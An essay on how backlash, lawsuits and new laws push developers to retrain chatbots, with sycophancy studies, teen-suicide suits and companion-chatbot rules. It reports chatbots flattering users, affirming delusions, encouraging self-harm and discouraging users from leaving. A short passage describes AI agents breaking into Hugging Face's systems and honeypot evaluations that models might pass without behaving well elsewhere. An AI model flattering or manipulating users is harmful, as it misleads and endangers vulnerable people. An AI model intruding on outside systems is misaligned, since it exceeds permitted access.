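An outside test supports part of the claim. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. Two research assistants graded every reply for sycophancy, encouragement of delusions, pushback and five other behaviours. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after adjusting for severity. But GPT-5 was only slightly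 better on the helpful behaviours, and it was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

Kirgis and colleagues also ran the conversations through the API, which lets programmers use a model outside the ChatGPT product. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly there as in the ordinary interface, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better. Testing only through the API would have overstated how much ChatGPT's users gained from the new model. When the team retested the same API endpoint two months later, the results reversed completely. Anyone tracing a change in behaviour to an outside event therefore needs to record the date and interface of every test, since a model's name may not identify what is being tested.

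Anthropic's figures also improved on one test. In automated conversations designed to draw out sycophancy, its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1, an earlier model. In a harder test, Anthropic gave each model the opening of a real conversation in which an older Claude may have been sycophantic, and had the model continue as if the earlier replies were its own. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and it reduced this tendency in Opus to make the model more pleasant. It thinks this probably explains Opus's lower correction rate.

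For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic used a classifier to look for sycophancy in about 38,000 real conversations in which people wanted personal guidance. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. For example, it sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. The overall rate was 18% when users pushed back on Claude's first answer and 9% when they didn't.

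Anthropic used these patterns of pushback to invent training scenarios. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the constitution. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions and improved on other topics too. Anthropic doesn't claim the new data caused the drop, since many other things changed between the two models. It also doesn't attribute the work to public complaints, and it had been testing Claude for sycophancy since 2022. The GPT-4o backlash therefore doesn't account for all of the industry's progress after April 2025.

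Progress has not been steady everywhere. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models and found mean sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was small but statistically reliable, and 3.0 only returned to about the level of 2.0. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. That is mildly reassuring, given the commercial incentive to win users' approval, but a lasting lesson from GPT-4o might have produced an industry-wide fall instead.

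Scores also depend heavily on how hard the user pushes. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) gave four models five prompts about dementia care, with increasing pressure to endorse an intervention, and scored how carefully each answer weighed the intervention from 0 to 7. GPT-5 fell from 7.0 on the first prompt to 4.0 on the last, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 5.2 to 3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 5.4 to 1.6 and Mistral Large from 6.0 to 0.2. GPT-5 scored highest on both prompts, which fits OpenAI's account of its training, but it still lost almost half its score. A launch test made up of neutral questions would miss most of this drop.

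### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and a different group of users protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts that some had grown attached to the older model's agreeable manner. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. According to OpenAI (2026), these users wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

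OpenAI says this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company improved the models' personality and support for creative work, and it gave users settings for warmth and enthusiasm and a choice of styles such as "Friendly". Although users choose their own settings, changing a model's personality usually involves training. So within a few months, one public reaction pushed OpenAI to train against flattery and another pushed it to make the model warmer.

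Warmth differs from sycophancy, since a friend can be kind while disagreeing. But Anthropic's difficulty with Opus 4.5 suggests that developers can't easily increase one without the other. OpenAI's announcement contains no sycophancy scores for GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, so we can't tell from it whether the second protest undid some of the work that followed the first.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that improvements were in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates how much the model mattered to the people who could use it. If only subscribers had access, and about 4% of ChatGPT's users subscribed, then 0.1% of all users would be about 2.5% of subscribers. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and that one woman told the BBC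 she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. The article also mentions the wrongful-death suits that name GPT-4o, which gave OpenAI a reason other than low usage to retire it.

This time the protest didn't save the model, though GPT-4o remained available to programmers through the API. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had already begun building their own versions. The people most attached to a model may therefore still be able to get its old behaviour after a company removes it from its own product.

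Neither group of protesters represented ChatGPT's users as a whole. People who lose a companion know what they have lost and have a strong reason to organise. Someone who now gets slightly more honest answers about her marriage may not notice the change, and is unlikely to petition to keep it. A developer that counts complaints will therefore hear more from people who miss the old model than from people who benefit from the new one.

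### Meta's promise to retrain its chatbots

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's leaked internal rules had permitted its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (Horwitz, 2025, *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports*). Meta called the language erroneous and removed it. Senator Josh Hawley told the company that he planned to investigate. On August 28, Common Sense Media (2025), a group that assesses media for children, published tests in which Meta AI readily promoted suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The group advised that nobody under 18 should use it.

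The next day, Meta said that it was training its AI systems not to engage with teenagers on self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, and to guide them to expert resources instead. Reuters (2025) reported that Meta was also training the systems to avoid flirty conversations with teenagers. Meta would limit teenagers to a select group of AI characters. Engadget's *Meta is re-training its AI so it won't discuss self-harm* adds that the measures would reach teenagers in English-speaking countries over the following weeks, and that Meta described them as in place "for now".

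Only one of the three parts of Meta's response concerned training. Deleting a passage from the internal rules changed the behaviour specification, and limiting the choice of characters is a product safeguard. The promised training would change the objective, but in its statement Meta didn't describe the rewards or examples it would use or give any test results. The training also depends on a safeguard that identifies teenagers, so a teenager who has registered as an adult may get the adult behaviour however well Meta trains the model.

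In January 2026, Meta went further and paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it developed a version for them (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). By then, the Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general were investigating, and a child safety trial was due to start in New Mexico within weeks (Engadget, 2026, *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*). Meta didn't announce that the retraining had failed, but a company fully confident in its retrained characters would have had less need to withdraw them. Under legal scrutiny, it is also much easier to prove that a feature is off than that a model behaves well.

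### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their reinforcement learning after their AI agents, which carry out tasks using software, had accessed outside organisations' systems. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deploying its latest models, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only once it was confident it had additional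 safeguards.

These pauses changed when the companies trained and, in Anthropic's case, which environments it used. A pause doesn't change a reward by itself, so if a company resumes with the same tasks and scoring, the model will learn much the same behaviour a few weeks late. The pause is useful only if the company uses it to change the environments, the scores or the controls around the agents.

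On September 9, OpenAI published a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which of the alignment evaluations for the launch it had built after training. The correction also covers how its "honeypot" evaluation, which tempts a model to misbehave, relates to training and to the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. This matters because a model may pass a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere. OpenAI also cautioned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

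Public anger probably explains less here than in the GPT-4o case, because both companies had strong reasons of their own to stop training agents that were breaking into other organisations' computers.

### When backlash works

The April 2025 backlash succeeded partly because a single screenshot could show anyone that ChatGPT had praised a terrible idea. The update had also made ChatGPT more flattering than many people enjoy. People tend to rate affirming answers highly, but Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants thought a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when the researchers made it more sycophantic than usual. Backlash may therefore remove excess flattery but leave the ordinary amount, which is harder to notice. A user who has told Claude only her side of a quarrel may mistake its agreement for good judgement, so Anthropic had to search thousands of conversations to find out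 how often this happened.

The cause was also easy to trace. The flattery began with a particular update on a known date, so OpenAI's engineers had a short list of changes to examine. Critics of Meta could similarly point to an approved sentence in the leaked document. When a company changes a model without announcing it, or the model's behaviour drifts over several versions, users may sense a difference but have no specific event to complain about. OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates is useful because it would give them one.

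Finally, OpenAI could easily reverse the update because it still had the previous model, and restoring it took about a day. It could bring GPT-4o back for subscribers in August for the same reason. Meta could delete a passage from its rules just as easily, but teaching a model to handle a distressed teenager well is slow, and there is no earlier version to return to. A developer that pauses a major training run loses time against its competitors, so it is unlikely to do so over complaints about tone.

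Rolling back an update restores the old rewards, and the old GPT-4o was already fairly sycophantic by OpenAI's later measurements. The larger improvement came when OpenAI scored sycophancy and used the scores to train GPT-5. Until then, in Holmström and Milgrom's terms, OpenAI had measured users' approval but not sycophancy, which gave approval an advantage. Users' complaints gave OpenAI a reason to build the new measure, but users couldn't build it themselves, and OpenAI still decides how much weight it gets in training.

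## How lawsuits change the developer's calculation

People who sue an AI developer can try to make it pay damages and hand over its records. Users who complained about GPT-4o could embarrass OpenAI but couldn't force it to do either. Since 2024, bereaved families and state governments have brought dozens of suits against chatbot companies, many over how agreeable or engaging the companies made their products. Most of the allegations remain unproven.

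### When a suit outweighs the revenue

A developer that cared only about money would change a training objective when the change saved more in expected legal costs than it gave up in revenue. The expected cost of a suit is the chance of losing it multiplied by the size of the judgment. The developer therefore makes the change if

$$\sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,L_i > \Delta R$$

Here $L_i$ is the judgment in suit $i$, $p_i$ is the chance of losing with the old objective, $q_i$ is the chance with the new one, and $\Delta R$ is the lost revenue.

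Suppose, with invented figures, that a company trains its chatbot with a reward for users' return visits and would lose $200 million by dropping that reward. It expects one lawsuit with a 10% chance of a $1 billion judgment, and dropping the reward would remove that risk. The suit's expected cost is $100 million, so the company keeps the reward. Eight such suits would have an expected cost of $800 million, so the company would save money by dropping the reward.

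The expected cost is the same whether the outcomes of the eight suits are independent or linked, but the danger to the company differs. If they are independent, the company has a 57% chance of losing at least one. If they all depend on the same disputed point, it has a 90% chance of losing none and a 10% chance of owing $8 billion, which might bankrupt it.

Retraining a model does little to help with a suit already filed, because it doesn't undo the injury. Existing suits affect training mainly because the company learns from them how many people may sue over the next model, and for how much. They also make it harder for the company to claim in a later case that it didn't know about the risk.

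A developer can often reduce its legal risk at lower cost without changing the training objective. Suppose an age check costs $50 million in revenue and cuts the chance of losing each of the eight suits from 10% to 3%. That reduces expected losses by $560 million. Dropping the reward as well might cut the chance from 3% to 1%, which reduces expected losses by another $160 million but still costs $200 million. The company would then install the age check and keep the reward.

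### Costs that arrive before a judgment

During discovery, the stage of a case when each side must give the other relevant documents, a chatbot company may have to produce its training configurations, product test results and messages about who chose a metric. One damaging email can make the company more likely to lose each similar case. Kentucky, for example, has sued Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters. According to The Indian Express, the state's complaint describes a March 2025 message to the company's help centre in which a user said a chatbot had turned aggressive and told them to throw themselves off a bridge. Kentucky can use a message like that to argue that the company knew of the danger.

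Discovery also gives companies a reason to measure less and write less down. When Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026, it quoted Altman's remark that people rely on ChatGPT too much. A developer that counts how many users become dependent on its chatbot, as its critics want, also produces evidence they can use against it.

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, takes the decision away from the company, which can't just pay damages and keep the old objective. If suits multiply, insurers may raise premiums well before a verdict, or exclude chatbot injuries from cover and leave the company to carry that risk itself. Investors also care about lawsuits because a company selling shares to the public has to disclose important legal threats. New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states days after the company filed for a stock market listing,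 according to Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

### What the families allege

The first well-known case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself, allegedly with encouragement from one of its chatbots. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders. Google denies any role in developing the product. Both companies settled with her in January 2026.

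In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI and Altman. They accuse the company of selling a defective product, putting profits ahead of child safety and failing to warn parents about known dangers. OpenAI blames Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company pointed out that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm, and that Adam had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. It also accused the family of quoting his chats selectively. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT the way it was programmed to act.

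OpenAI's defence against the family's case is stronger if the answers were a rare failure that a user caused by breaking the rules, and weaker if the model was doing what its rewards had taught it to do, such as agreeing and keeping the conversation going. Records of those rewards would help a jury decide.

In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the eight cases in the original coordination request. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and four include claims under California's law against deliberately aiding a suicide. Coordination lets plaintiffs share documents and expert witnesses, so each new suit costs less to bring, though it doesn't decide who is right.

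Some plaintiffs explicitly object to sycophancy. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Jacob Irwin of Wisconsin alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" while knowing that some users would suffer depression and psychosis.

Plaintiffs in these cases rely on several legal theories, and each encourages a different response from the developer.

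| Theory | What the plaintiff argues | What might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was unreasonably dangerous as the company built it | Retraining the model, or keeping vulnerable people away from it |
| Failure to warn | The company knew of a danger and didn't tell users | A clear warning |
| Consumer deception | The company misled people about safety | Dropping the claim, or making it true |

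Only defective design gives a developer a strong reason to reconsider its rewards, and even then an age limit may be enough.

### What courts have ruled

Design claims face an old obstacle because strict liability covers products and not services. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product has to pay even if it was careful. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that courts have typically treated software as a service, and OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service".

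The judge in *Garcia* let the claims for defective design and failure to warn go ahead in May 2025. Lawyers disagree about how much she decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reads the ruling as treating the chatbot as a product, because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the issue remained open. Both readings have some merit because at that stage a judge decides only whether a case could succeed if the allegations are true. The case settled before Garcia had to prove them.

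Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output as speech that users have a right to receive. The judge let the company assert its users' rights, but she wasn't prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. If a higher court held that it was, a state would find it much harder to punish a company for the way its chatbot talks.

The other broad defence is Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. It fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the replies. In social media cases, judges have also distinguished claims about users' posts, which the law bars, from claims about a platform's design. According to National Law Review, the defence is very unlikely to work for chatbots. There seems to be no later ruling on either defence in a chatbot case.

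Plaintiffs who get past these defences still have to prove that the chatbot caused an injury the law recognises. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because the state's product liability law requires physical injury. Under that rule, someone who falls out with a friend after a chatbot takes her side would have no case. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues instead that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

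One alleged flaw in training can lead to several suits over the same events. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to throw out the federal case as a duplicate. Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, because whether the model encouraged harm to others is a different issue from whether it encouraged self-harm.

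### The attorneys general

State attorneys general can avoid some of these difficulties because consumer protection laws generally let them seek penalties for misleading claims without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. On December 9, 2025, a group of 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, warning that "sycophantic and delusional" outputs might violate consumer protection and children's privacy laws, according to Mondaq. The letter didn't require the companies to retrain their models, but they would find it hard to claim in court later that nobody had raised the problem.

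Kentucky sued Character.AI the following month. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, the state alleges that the company designed its chatbots to create emotional attachment and told parents the chatbots were safe for minors. The state wants a permanent injunction. An unredacted version of the complaint quotes chatbots encouraging self-harm and starvation. It isn't clear how those chats were produced, which matters because a tester can push a chatbot into saying things few users would see.

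The multistate subpoena of June 12, 2026 went further than the letter by demanding records about OpenAI's advertising, its efforts to keep users engaged, sycophancy, its handling of health data, and its treatment of minors and older people. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would engage constructively. If it hands over its training records, investigators could learn how heavily it weighs users' approval and return visits, though the public may learn this only if a case reaches court.

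On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It can seek up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, so the possible penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. If the court counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a violation, the maximum would be $1 billion.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately but share lawyers and long identical passages. This looks like the hypothetical case of eight suits that depend on the same disputed point, although eight courts applying eight states' laws may still disagree. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also cite sycophancy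 and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement and dependency. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

In November, California sued over the Hugging Face attack, and Oregon sued over harm to children. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Oregon wants at least $2.035 billion, a figure that reflects how many of its children use ChatGPT or have access to it. Oregon has little more than 1% of the US population, so the same claim per person across the country would exceed $150 billion. An opening demand is a poor predictor of a judgment, but Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion to settle claims over teenagers and social media, so OpenAI can't dismiss the possibility of a very large payout.

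Several states also want OpenAI to give up profits. This remedy removes the incentive entirely only if the company is sure to lose. A developer with a 10% chance of losing would still expect to keep 90% of what the disputed design earned, so the calculation changes only if penalties are added to the forfeited profits.

### What the states ask of training

Arizona makes the most direct allegation about a training objective. Its attorney general, Kris Mayes, accused OpenAI of "embedding a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails", as quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026). In terms of the cover letter example, she alleges that approval carries too much weight and that the safeguards can't make up for it. OpenAI has admitted something close to this about the April 2025 update, but it has not admitted that it intended the result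 or that the fault persists.

The requested remedies are less precise. Geo News (2026) reports that the eight states want penalties, damages, and orders changing how ChatGPT operates, particularly with young users. Florida's requests include an order against collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, and Irwin asks for "reasonable safeguards". OpenAI could satisfy much of this without changing the rewards it uses to train its models.

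Arkansas is asking for limits on advanced AI testing and on the development of self-improving models until further safeguards are in place, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. These limits would restrict training itself. Geo News describes the condition as ensuring that such models align with human values. A judge would struggle to enforce that condition, because no agreed test could show that OpenAI had met it.

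An order against sycophancy would be easier to write, but it would still need a fixed set of test conversations, a maximum sycophancy score and a tester other than OpenAI. A court could also order changes in who makes decisions, for example separating revenue targets from safety decisions.

### What the companies changed

Character.AI first tried training a separate model for teenagers, which it announced in December 2024, less than two months after Garcia sued. In October 2025, it said it would end open-ended chats with its characters for under-18s by November 25, and it limited those chats to two hours a day until then. Meta later promised retraining too, then withdrew its characters from teenagers. An age limit gives a company no reason to change what it trains the adult model to do.

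Most of OpenAI's changes are also product safeguards. It introduced parental controls in September 2025 and has since added age prediction, break reminders and wider access to crisis hotlines. It also routes some sensitive conversations to safer models. According to Thubron, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s after the Raines sued, but relaxed some restrictions on mental health topics a month later.

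In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Common Sense Media then tested it with more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. According to Oregon's complaint, the product offered no hotline, named professional or other source of help in a quarter of cases. OpenAI could cite the new product in answer to older allegations, but the product also gave the states new evidence.

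### OpenAI's work on distress and dependence

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) describes a new version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained to recognise distress, avoid affirming delusions and encourage relationships with real people. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated responses from different models or advised on the approach. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers and used them to train the model and measure its progress. It also made the relevant parts of its Model Spec more explicit.

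OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. It didn't say what score would block a release.

The results below come from OpenAI. The first and third columns of figures compare the new GPT-5 with an earlier GPT-5, while the clinicians compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

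| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired answers in live use | Fall according to clinicians | Acceptable answers in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The automated tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so a score of 27% doesn't mean that the earlier model usually failed people in distress. The gains also look larger in these tests than in the clinicians' ratings. For emotional reliance, undesired answers fell from 50% to 3% in the automated test, a drop of 94%, but clinicians found a drop of 42%. For suicide and self-harm, the drops were much closer, at 61% in the automated test and 52% in the clinicians' ratings.

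The different baselines could explain part of this. But the gap is widest in the two areas where OpenAI had only just made testing standard, and OpenAI judged the model by the same guides it had used to train the model. The model may have learned OpenAI's definition of a good answer better than it learned what clinicians want. Clinicians' ratings matched each other in 71–77% of cases.

It's hard to know how much of this work the lawsuits caused. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the Raines sued, and it reports in *Helping people when they need it most* that the model gave more than 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Seven more suits were filed in California courts in November, after the October update. The Raine case may have sped up or widened the work, but OpenAI was already moving in this direction. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the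 company says it will keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation".

The changes also probably cost OpenAI little. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, in 0.03% of messages. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people, any of whom might come to serious harm and have families who sue. But even if the new answers shortened all of those conversations, OpenAI would lose very little use. It later gave ChatGPT summaries of earlier warning signs in a user's conversations and found no meaningful difference in which everyday responses users preferred. Even one expected lawsuit can justify a change that costs the company so little.

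Developers have less reason to reduce ordinary flattery. It occurs in many more conversations and users like it, so reducing it could lower approval and return visits more. It also seldom causes an injury that a family could sue over. The eight states' consumer protection suits could change this if a court accepted that ChatGPT's trained tendency to agree with users makes claims about its trustworthiness misleading. OpenAI would then face penalties over how ChatGPT answers everyday questions, including the one about the cover letter.

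## How chatbot laws forbid purposes, behaviours or omissions

The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths have also influenced lawmakers in the United States and abroad. Chinese policy discussions often cite the Character.AI case, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), and China now has detailed national rules for chatbots that people form relationships with. Washington and California have passed shorter laws on companion chatbots, and the European Union has a general ban on manipulative AI.

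Chatbot laws contain three kinds of rule. Some forbid a company from having a certain purpose, such as making users dependent. Others forbid chatbot behaviours, such as discouraging a user from leaving. The rest make it illegal to omit a required step, such as a notice, a crisis protocol or a test. Only a ban on a purpose applies directly to the training objective, but it is also the hardest to enforce.

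### Bans on a purpose

The Cyberspace Administration of China first proposed a ban on designing for dependence in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), its draft rules for AI services that imitate a person and interact with users emotionally. The draft forbade providers to adopt as a "design goal" (设计目标) replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology, or inducing addiction and dependence. Five agencies issued the final rules in April 2026, effective July 15. The final text keeps the ban but replaces "design goal" with "service goal", according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

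The word "design" also disappears from two other places in the same article. The list of stages in a service's life now starts with deployment, and providers must deploy safety measures alongside the service's functions rather than design them together. The drafters therefore probably changed the term on purpose. The new wording fits commercial decisions better than engineering ones. A manager who sets a target for return visits after launch is choosing a goal for the service, even if nobody trained the model with that goal in mind. But a company that trains a model and licenses it to a companion app could argue that the app's operator is responsible for the app's goals. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for leaving unclear whom they regulate, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

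To comply, a developer could list every reward signal and release metric linked to return visits, conversation length or spending, and remove those that reward dependence. It could also limit some measure of dependence, as Safe RLHF does for harmfulness, but it would first have to find such a measure. Hours of use are not enough on their own, because a novelist may spend all day editing with a chatbot and still see her friends in the evening.

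Removing the purpose also doesn't always remove the effect. Nobody at Meta wanted a chatbot that said goodbye again and again, but the reward for hearts produced one. A model trained on user approval could similarly learn to encourage dependence, even if no document or line of code names that as a goal.

To prove a breach, a regulator needs evidence of the company's purpose. Frequent return visits are weak evidence, since people also come back to a useful product. A memo recommending a particular farewell because lonely users stay longer would be much stronger. Chinese regulators can inspect companies and summon their executives, but they also rely on the companies' own safety assessments. The draft required these assessments to cover compliance with the article that contained the ban. The final list of topics adds the handling of training data but no longer mentions compliance with that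 article.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans cover systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, although EPR's summary of the second ban mentions only the objective. The distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

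European regulators can therefore win some cases without finding internal documents that prove intent, though a company could still argue that a technique its model picked up in training wasn't "purposefully" manipulative. Regulators must also prove that behaviour was distorted and that harm was at least likely, which China's ban on a goal doesn't require. The European Commission's guidance on the bans runs to well over 100 pages, according to Inside Privacy. It isn't binding, and the Commission wants regulators to assess each case individually, as Freshfields explains. A developer therefore can't use the guidance to set a single pass mark for a launch test.

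### Bans on a behaviour

Washington's HB 2225, which the governor signed on March 24, 2026, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to chatbots that respond in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. If an operator knows that a user is under 18, or aims its chatbot at minors, it must take "reasonable measures to prohibit the use of manipulative engagement techniques". Mayer Brown (2026) quotes this duty from the enacted law. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) gives eight examples:

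- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic relationship
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- outputs designed to isolate the user from family or friends, or make the user rely only on the chatbot
- encouraging a minor to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
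- statements designed to discourage breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

Three of these examples use the word "designed", so they again depend on purpose. A parent could show from a transcript that a chatbot told her son to keep a secret from her, but she might need the company's records to show that its praise was "designed" to prolong use.

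A ban on feigned loneliness at log-off is fairly easy to turn into training. The developer can collect conversations in which users say they have to go, and use a classifier to filter out replies that express hurt or blame before training. It can then have a grader score the model's farewells and subtract a penalty for the forbidden ones. The penalty has to be larger than any extra reward the farewell gets for other qualities. If a pleading farewell scores 0.2 higher on approval than a plain one and approval has a weight of 0.5, the pleading farewell gets 0.1 more reward, so a weighted penalty of 0.05 would be too small.

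A launch test has to be large to catch rare behaviour. If a model produces a forbidden farewell once in 1,000 log-offs, a test with 500 log-offs has a 61% chance of finding none. The developer needs about 3,000 log-offs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At that rate, a service with a million teenage users who each log off once a day would produce about 1,000 forbidden farewells daily.

An earlier version of the Washington State Legislature's bill required operators to prohibit the techniques, while the later version requires "reasonable measures" against them. Developers cannot guarantee that a language model will never produce a certain kind of sentence, but they can show that they filtered the data, trained against the behaviour and tested the result. The softer wording gives them a reason to do this work and keep records of it. It also means that one bad transcript may not prove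 a breach.

The bill treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection act, and users can sue, as Hunton notes. However, that act compensates people for injury to their business or property, which may not include a teenager's distress. Operators of chatbots not aimed at minors might also prefer not to know their users' ages, because their duty depends on that knowledge.

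China's rules go further because they also protect adults. One clause, on "excessively catering to users", comes close to banning sycophancy, but translators disagree about how much it covers. In City-Yuwa's version, a chatbot breaches the clause if it caters to users so much that it induces dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. The English summary in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) joins these conditions with "or", so excessive flattery alone could be a breach. A regulator would have to show that the chatbot's behaviour damaged someone's relationships under the first reading, but under the second it could compare the model's sycophancy score with a limit, if the authorities ever set one.

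Much everyday flattery would fall outside even the stricter reading. China's rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so they probably don't apply to a chatbot that wrongly praises a cover letter.

### Required steps

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), mostly lists steps that operators must take. They must give notice that the chatbot isn't human wherever a reasonable person might think it was. They must have a protocol for suicidal users, publish it and, from July 2027, report each year on how often they refer people to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Someone injured by a violation can claim the greater of actual damages or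 $1,000 per violation.

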